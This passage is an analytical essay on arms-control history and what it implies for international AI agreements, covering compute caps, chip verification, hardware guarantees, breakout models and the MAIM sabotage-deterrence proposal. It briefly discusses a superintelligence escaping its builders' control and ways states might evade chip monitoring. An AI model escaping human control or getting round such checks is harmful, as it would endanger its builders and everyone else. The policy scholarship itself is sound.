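SALT I may have restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States, since the Soviet Union had been adding launchers for years and nobody knows how many more it would have built. Both sides at least gained a more predictable rival. Each knew how many launchers the other was allowed, so neither had to prepare for the worst case. This served Schelling and Halperin's aim of making the competition cheaper and less risky.

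### When one side loses interest

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and ended the required exchanges of data, though both governments said they still observed the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in more than half a century.

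Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump ignored the offer. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that he objected to a treaty with "only one nuclear power". China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, so a treaty with Russia alone would now limit what the United States can build against both countries without limiting China.

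Trump wants China in a new treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal is so much smaller. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads. A three-way treaty that froze arsenals at their current size would leave China with about 15 per cent of the American total, a far worse ratio than the 60 per cent Japan resented in the 1922 naval treaty. Japan accepted its ratio because it could not afford to keep building. China can improve its position by waiting, since experts expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

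Little has replaced the treaty. In February the Kremlin said that Russian and American negotiators had agreed on the need for talks as soon as possible. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman made that complaint in late September. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

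One signatory's loss of interest was therefore enough to end the limits. How much they had restrained either side is harder to judge. Both sides say they kept to the limits for the three years after Russia suspended its participation, even though neither could inspect the other, which suggests that neither badly wanted to exceed them. If one side now puts many more warheads on its existing missiles, that would suggest the treaty had held it back. But satellites can count missile silos, not the warheads inside them, so outsiders may take a long time to find out.

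### Do states only sign what they would have done anyway?

Downs and colleagues raised this possibility about treaties in general. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. These scholars concluded that violations usually come from vague wording, a lack of resources or unexpected events, and that help and discussion work better than penalties.

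Downs and colleagues accept the finding that compliance is high but not the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign and rarely negotiate one they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that they sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to school orchestras that hold 75 per cent fewer rehearsals after budget cuts but make about as few mistakes as orchestras in a rival district that made no cuts, because they have switched to easier pieces. They argue that judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

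In one model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no treaty. If one cheats on an agreed cut, the other punishes it by suspending the deal for a number of rounds. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With an interest rate of 5 per cent per round, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the model, but the general result is that deeper limits need harsher punishment, and some are too deep for any punishment to protect.

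Their examples come from trade and the environment as well as arms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, often praised as a model treaty, restricted CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But most of the cuts came before states ratified it, and one study they cite concluded that the treaty recorded reductions polluters were already prepared to make. When trade rules became much stricter, governments strengthened enforcement too. The old trade system had authorised sanctions only once, while the World Trade Organization made authorisation almost automatic.

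Some arms treaties did lead to large changes. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles, and the START agreements cut strategic missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. None of these treaties contained penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues agree that the cuts were deep compared with earlier plans, but they doubt that those plans are the right comparison, because the Soviet system that made them no longer existed. That doubt is reasonable for the early 1990s. But if they set aside every deep treaty that follows a political change, it is hard to see what evidence could count against their argument.

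The Washington Naval Treaty is a better test, because the governments that signed it survived. They scrapped ships and abandoned others already under construction, so they clearly departed from their plans, although the slump would have delayed some of the building anyway. The treaty also had more violations than any other arms agreement, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a demanding treaty with no enforcement. Two American carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over their 33,000-ton limit, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each about 20 per cent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

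To separate a treaty's effect from what states already wanted, researchers need the budgets and building plans from before the negotiations. They can also look at how the same parties behave when the rules change, as they did for oil tankers. An international agreement limited tankers' oil discharges at sea from 1954 to 1978, but tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount, and in some cases thirty times. New rules then required them to carry separate tanks for ballast water and allowed ports to detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the ship's operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners installed the tanks, even though they had good financial reasons not to.

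The tanker rules changed what owners did, so treaties can do more than record existing plans. But the rules worked once violations became easy to detect and expensive, which supports the view that deep limits need enforcement. If that view also holds for AI, a working US-China incident channel would be poor evidence that the two countries could keep a cap on training. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades.

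### How AI differs from battleships and bombs

AI's commercial value makes a treaty limiting it harder to join. Battleships were an expense for the governments that built them, so a limit saved money. A limit on AI would cost companies sales and governments tax revenue and growth. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who helped draft the treaty proposal with the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, roughly estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC market, which was worth around $10 billion. Saving money is mainly a reason to limit military AI, which governments pay for themselves.

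Private ownership also makes AI harder to limit by treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that private companies now drive AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons, and that companies may give too little weight to national interests. Private shipyards built many of the battleships of 1921, but only navies bought them, so a government could end a programme by cancelling its orders. AI developers have millions of customers besides governments, so a government that signs a limit must also pass and enforce rules for firms that may resist them.

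Negotiators in 1922 could cap warships at 35,000 tons because everyone broadly understood what a bigger ship could do. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous AI system. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and concludes that the driver should brake early. A more optimistic government can use the same uncertainty to argue that the danger is far off and that an early cap would needlessly forbid useful systems. Unclear thresholds therefore make caps harder to agree on. They matter less for measures without caps, such as sharing information about military AI, which Fujimoto and Benz suggest may be more realistic for now.

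Rapid change makes agreements harder to keep. Although the Washington conference took only about three months, aircraft carriers had begun to overtake battleships before the treaty lapsed. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI could change during the negotiations themselves. A cap on training compute could also shift effort into better algorithms, as the cap on battleships shifted it into carriers. But rapid change may also make some agreements easier to sign, because a leader that expects to be overtaken soon has a reason to settle early, as Britain did in 1921.

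A treaty is easier to join when the weapon could accidentally harm its own builder. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, but Scher argues that a superintelligence outside human control would kill its builders too, so a government that fears this enough has little to gain from cheating. However, governments had seen what an atomic bomb could do at Hiroshima before Baruch made his offer, while the case for stopping superintelligence rests on a forecast about something nobody has built.

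## How does the fear of cheating decide who will sign?

A government that doubts this forecast, or thinks it could control what it built, might sign a limit and then break it in secret. Its rivals know this and will want a way to catch it. A government that means to comply can prove it by letting inspectors in, yet states seldom agree to limit their arms, with or without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections can prevent a deal by revealing too much. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns about its defences and how to attack it. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other may attack it, build up its own forces or offer it a deal. A deal works only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping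 the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

The model implies that the two sides could always make a deal if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however much a state could gain by cheating. Breakout is tempting because secrecy gives the cheat a head start. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of its rival's cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. The same is true of the invented race game at a 5 per cent risk, where a state gains by cheating only while its rival keeps pausing.

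### What else the inspectors would see

States can agree to arms limits without inspections if they can check on each other from outside. Between the world wars, France would not accept general arms limits without inspections, because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weak. Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal weaknesses in its own forces. The great powers did limit battleships, and Coe and Vaynman think this was possible because spies could do the checking, though the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty. Spies could misjudge a cruiser's weight much more easily than they could overlook an extra battleship.

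Outside checks were not enough in Iraq's case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. American intelligence agencies had few other ways to check, and Iraq had deceived them before, so in 2002 they presumed the programmes continued. The United States invaded the following year. Its suspicion had some basis, because Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

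Coe and Vaynman also study the Cold War, and they calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important. But because Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety and not at random, the cases can't be used to estimate how often the same problem has prevented agreements elsewhere.

### Telling a weapon from a product

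Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to see.

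| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that restrict inspectors or rely on intelligence |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Missiles were once harder to limit. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviet government refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I followed.

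Coe and Vaynman attribute this success to the superpowers' improved ability to watch each other from outside. Vaynman and Volpe accept that better satellites helped, but argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. If they are right, better surveillance may not help an AI agreement much, since data centres look much alike from outside.

AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons, because businesses and armed forces use the same models for thousands of different tasks. But AI chips can be counted, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with them.

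The members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention avoided the problem by leaving out inspections. The treaty bans germ weapons, but the equipment that produces vaccines can also produce anthrax, so checking compliance would mean closely inspecting many laboratories and drug factories. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recounts that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, later admitted to violations. Negotiators eventually drafted inspection rules, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would put defence and company secrets at risk.

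The convention now has 189 parties, and Finke notes that none has used its right to withdraw. This is a weak sign of success, because a state that can cheat with little fear of being caught has no need to leave.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it included inspections. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's supervision. Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of negotiations and conclude that the governments accepted inspections once they no longer expected inspectors to learn much beyond whether each side was complying.

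Those inspections helped the two countries disarm, but they couldn't keep either country interested in the treaty thirty years later. They ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and by then neither side had the right to send inspectors. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because the treaty did not restrict China.

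### Joining and complying

A harsh penalty discourages cheating, but it can also discourage honest parties from joining. Inspectors make mistakes, and a party that has kept every rule may still face an accusation it can't disprove. A small model separates the two decisions. Let

- G be what a party gains by cheating;
- F be the penalty;
- d be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat;
- f be the chance that they wrongly accuse a party that complies.

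A cheat can expect to lose dF and an honest party fF. Cheating therefore adds (d − f)F to the expected penalty, and a party complies if

(d − f)F ≥ G.

It joins if the agreement's benefit to it, B, is greater than the penalty it can expect to suffer by mistake:

B > fF.

Suppose a party would gain 30 by cheating, and the agreement is worth 8 to it. The table shows what happens if the penalty is just large enough to deter cheating.

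| Chance of catching a cheat (d) | Chance of a false accusation (f) | Penalty needed (F) | Expected loss from false accusations (fF) | Does the party join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 86 | 4.3 | Yes |

In the first row, the party stays out even though it would have complied. Because inspection is weak, its partners must threaten a penalty of 100 to deter cheating, and the risk of being penalized by mistake outweighs the benefit of the agreement. Better detection makes the party willing to sign because a smaller penalty is then enough. Halving the rate of false accusations also makes it willing to sign, even if inspectors catch no more cheats than before.

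Better detection usually requires more access, which can expose secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. In the second row, the party gains 8 from the agreement and expects to lose 5 to false accusations, for a net gain of 3. If the extra inspectors expose secrets worth more than 3, it will stay out.

The penalty also has to be believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, claims that the United States is slow to act on violations because officials want to protect the negotiating process. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, which fits this claim, though one case can't establish a pattern. If a cheat in the second row expects its partners to impose the penalty only half the time, the threatened penalty of 50 has an expected value of only 25. Cheating then adds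 15 to its expected losses, half of what it stands to gain.

A fixed fine is a simplification, especially for agreements between great powers. When one side breaks an arms treaty, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too, which hurts both. The other side may therefore overlook small violations, and its partners can predict this.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explores how large d could be for AI by considering how the United States and China might check on each other, assuming that either might use a state's resources to cheat.

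The first step would be to locate the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. Future chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location.

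Finding a chip doesn't show what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre's operator records the work its chips do, and inspectors re-run samples of that work on computers both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

That could be hard to show. A training run just over the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single chip about 700,000 hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second (a rough figure for an H100 in training). A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a run completed in one month would use about a tenth of them. If the run were spread over a year, it would use less than 1 per cent of the year's chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule it out. A cheat could also divide the run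 among several data centres, which is why Scher and Thiergart think even fairly small ones may need monitoring.

One of their more promising ideas is to slow the flow of data between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could still run a model that answers users' questions, but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code, so this method should expose fewer secrets than most.

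Governments might also want to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. A sealed section of a chip could run tests both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would resist a determined state, and consider the tests themselves immature. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology and could reveal many kinds of violation.

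In November 2024, they judged that most of the technical methods needed years of development. They still thought governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace the missing technology. The methods available now therefore expose the most information, and Britain and Iraq refused that kind of access. A government that wants an agreement quickly would have to accept these methods or settle for less certainty.

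### When the chips enforce the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies hardware that might expose less. A tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip would prove what the chip had done without revealing everything else about the work. Governments could use it to check on each other and retaliate if they found cheating. Or they could program the chips to refuse forbidden work, and require most or all members to sign any change to the rules.

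Aarne and Petrie think the second arrangement would probably be less stable, even though no government could walk out of it overnight. A government that secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and the rivals would need time to unlock them. Under the first arrangement, the rivals could start racing as soon as they detected the cheating.

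They express the temptation to break out in a single condition. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, the risk of catastrophe in a race is p, and the first side to defect wins with probability q, both sides will keep the agreement as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, the agreement holds if q is below about 0.74. Fast detection should keep q close to 0.5, because the other side would join the race almost immediately. A secret method of unlocking chips would raise q.

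The condition assigns a value of 0 to both losing the race and a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing is worth half as much as the agreement, the limit on q falls from 0.74 to about 0.61, and detection has to be faster. The values of W and p are also Aarne and Petrie's judgements.

Hardware checks catch large-scale tampering more easily than small-scale tampering. If inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device when there are 1,000 of them, and about a 10 per cent chance when there are 100. A secret training run needs many chips, so it is likely to leave traces, but Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device.

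They expected self-enforcing chips to work better than ordinary verification in one situation, where a few hours of cheating could produce a decisive advantage. Retaliation would then come too late, and only chips that blocked the prohibited work would help. They considered this implausible in 2025. Ordinary verification also leaves everyone with unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement collapsed.

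### A pact that gets harder to keep

An agreement may weaken as it ages, even if inspectors do the same work every month. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a pause between a leader and a laggard six months behind. Neither improves its AI models during the pause, so the gap stays at six months, but both keep acquiring chips.

If the laggard secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. Copying the leader speeds it up at first, but as it gets closer it has less to copy and must rely on its own research. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years it needs 5.7 months. The longer the laggard waits, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

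In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. A cheat caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) ≈ 32 per cent.

Inspectors who would miss two-thirds of secret advances can therefore deter a government that does this calculation, but they would offer little protection against one that cheated anyway. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32 per cent, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. In the main example, the cost exceeds 1.5 after 18.9 months.

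| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both sides carry out the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The laggard has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

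These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for some of the values behind the payoffs, and the model leaves out false accusations and the secrets that inspectors might expose. It also assumes that the laggard wins something decisive by passing the leader during the pause. But in Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, a leader that failed to respond would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, because it would overtake the laggard again after restarting.

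The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If both sides can accumulate chips during a pause, a later breakout becomes faster, so inspectors who were good enough at the start may not be good enough two years later. Gan tests this on a pause from 2035 to 2040 proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With the main example's numbers, the pause would fail in its second year unless monitoring became much cheaper. Limiting the growth of compute would keep the laggard's catch-up time from shrinking, but the two governments would have to agree on much more.

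### How long should the promise last?

A government may sign more readily if it knows it can leave. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none specified the conditions for ending its limits altogether. They mostly set out how a single member can withdraw. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea claimed the same right when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

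Finke recommends a five-year term for a compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries. A new organisation would spend that time working out how to judge when development could safely resume. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions for resuming, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

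The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a large data centre, about four months in the fastest case so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

A right to leave an agreement can reduce cheating as well as encourage joining, since a government that changes its mind can leave legally. But leaving legally requires notice, which removes the head start, so a government that wants a decisive lead would still rather cheat. Four months' notice may also be too short for rivals to rebuild research teams they have dismantled.

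James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that lasting agreements can also be harder to reach. States have to settle the terms before they can enforce them. A long future together makes enforcement easier, as in the repeated race game, but it also means the parties will live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

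Suppose two governments disagree over a provision worth 2 units a year to whichever gets its way, and each would lose 10 units if the treaty were delayed by a year. If the treaty lasts three years, the provision is worth 6 units, so neither should delay the treaty for a year to get it. If the treaty lasts 20 years, the provision is worth 40 units, ignoring any discount for the future, so a government should accept a year's delay if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that the other will give in.

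Better verification can therefore slow negotiations, because parties bargain harder over a treaty they expect to last. They would bargain hardest over a freeze that fixed the leader's advantage for decades. Finke's five-year term lowers these stakes, but it also leaves a cheater with less future cooperation to lose. Finke warns that developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend its final months preparing to race.

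## Can threats take the place of an agreement, or bring one about?

A government that doubts its rival's promises can also use deterrence to prevent a breakout, which means threatening a response that would make the breakout not worth attempting. The rival doesn't have to agree to a threat, so a government can make one even after negotiations fail.

### What makes a nuclear threat work

A nuclear power can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker in return. Suppose two enemies have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of the victim's. The victim would still have 50, enough to ruin most of the attacker's large cities.

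The attacker also has to believe the victim would fire. Revenge would not bring back a destroyed country, so its leaders might decide not to retaliate. But the attacker has so much to lose that even a slight risk of retaliation matters. If the attacker values a conquest at 10 and its own cities at 1,000, a 1 per cent chance of losing them cancels out the gain.

Finally, both sides must know which acts would trigger the threatened response. Nobody is likely to mistake an invasion or a nuclear explosion for anything else.

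### Why two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable

Missile defences can upset this balance. A system that can shoot down 50 missiles is little use against an attack by 1,000, but if a surprise attack first destroyed all but 50 of them, the system could stop the rest. A state that builds one may therefore seem to be preparing to strike first, and its rival will want more missiles to be sure of getting some through.

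Soviet leaders at first rejected this argument. They began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, urged limits on such systems in 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defending one's people was moral. Then the United States started building its own system. By 1970 the Soviet Union was asking for a treaty on missile defences alone, since it risked losing a race to build them against a country with better technology. President Nixon insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, which led to the SALT I freeze.

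The Americans also had reasons to stop. Their system was expensive, many scientists doubted it would work, and it survived in the Senate in 1969 only on a tied vote. Missiles with several warheads were making it cheaper to overwhelm a defence than to build one.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota but shut that site down in 1976. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere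 with the other's satellites.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty depended on deterrence. It was safe to sign because the United States and the Soviet Union could still destroy each other. A government that secretly built 50 extra interceptors would still have faced thousands of warheads. A nationwide defence would have taken years to build and needed huge radars that satellites could see. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the Soviet government later admitted was a violation. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, since one radar could not stop its missiles.

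By 2001 American leaders worried less about Russia than about a small missile attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide defences, even a system meant to stop only a handful of missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

Russia could do little to punish the United States for leaving the ABM Treaty. Its missiles could still overwhelm the defences Bush was planning, and Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 the two countries signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. But Russia abandoned START II, an earlier arms treaty, the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 Putin presented a new generation of missiles as a response to American defences, though Russia might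 have built them anyway.

### Sabotage before the fact

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to AI in a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none makes the attempt.

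Their argument holds even if the rivals don't assume the worst about each other's intentions, because a superintelligence that escaped its builder's control would threaten the builder's rivals too.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates two claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI) that readers often confuse. The first is a forecast that states will sabotage each other's ASI projects, or hold back for fear of being sabotaged. The second is advice that governments should encourage this standoff and make it more stable, on the grounds that it is the safest realistic way to develop ASI.

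MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states threaten to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this gets the Cold War backwards, since peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but deny that it matters, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also point out that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, whereas a state that wants to retaliate has to know whom to punish.

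### Seeing a project in time

A state has to find a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would mostly watch chips and data centres, and could miss an advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed far less infrastructure than they expected. Each government would also have to watch many laboratories at once. This is probably easier for China than for the United States, since American companies are less secure and American law restricts domestic counterintelligence.

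A government may lose everything if it misses a rival's bid for dominance, or may attack a country that was holding back if it sees a bid where there is none. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is racing for superintelligence, and that spies detect nine out of ten such races but also raise a false alarm in one out of ten years without a race. They would raise an alarm in 14 per cent of years, and only about a third of those alarms would be real.

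Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make a race to superintelligence more dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but a false alarm does more harm if the government has already promised to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use inspections and other forms of transparency as well as spying, which would reduce the errors but also bring back the problem of what else inspectors might see.

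### Recognising the line

Deterrence normally needs a red line, a clearly communicated limit that the other side knows not to cross. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, of which this is one. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American research group.)

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human direction. David Abecassis, who helped draft the treaty proposal with the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, objects that such a process could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, it would take months to years.

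If companies automate their research gradually, there may also be no obvious moment at which they cross the line. Delaney notes that a government could increase its computing power in steps too small to justify an attack. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", and unevenly across fields.

A threat can deter even if it doesn't specify exactly what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But an attacker knows when it is attacking, while a government might not know that one of its own companies had just automated the last part of its research.

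### Having the means, and stopping there

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, most developers have weak security, and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND are more sceptical in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. By Mazarr's account, they argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that won the race before an attack came could also use its new system to prevent one.

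Past sabotage makes the threat of sabotage somewhat more credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But North Korea built its bomb anyway. China and the United States are also much more dangerous targets, because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Germany nor Iran had.

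Both governments would therefore want a series of escalating responses that began with covert interference and left room to negotiate before anyone used missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that projects may become so well protected against covert sabotage and cyberattacks that rivals can threaten only missile strikes.

This is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects too much. Delaney lists a similar option for governments that favour MAIM, stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity. A government that did this would also leave its models easier for anyone to steal.

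Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China will then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give the plan about a 25 per cent chance of working. They are one analyst's guesses, and raising each to 80 per cent would double the result. Still, the plan is less likely to work than any single step, because several uncertain steps have to succeed in turn.

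### Would it deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that sabotage is a large enough penalty to deter a state from pursuing an AI project. If rivals sabotage the project, the state loses only what it would have lost by giving the project up, so it might as well try.

This can be put in a formula. Suppose a state gets 0 if it holds back, gains V if it wins the race, and loses K if sabotage stops it. If the chance of successful sabotage is s, the state will hold back when

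s ≥ V/(V + K).

If winning is worth 100 and the state would lose only the 20 it had invested, sabotage must have at least an 83 per cent chance of success to deter it. If the risk of sabotage starting a war raises the expected loss to 200, a 33 per cent chance is enough. Much of the deterrent therefore comes from the risk of war. A ladder of limited responses is supposed to reduce that risk, so sabotage has to be more reliable when the two sides control escalation better.

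Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that will not stop. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its rivals would learn its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They doubt any state would continue whatever the consequences.

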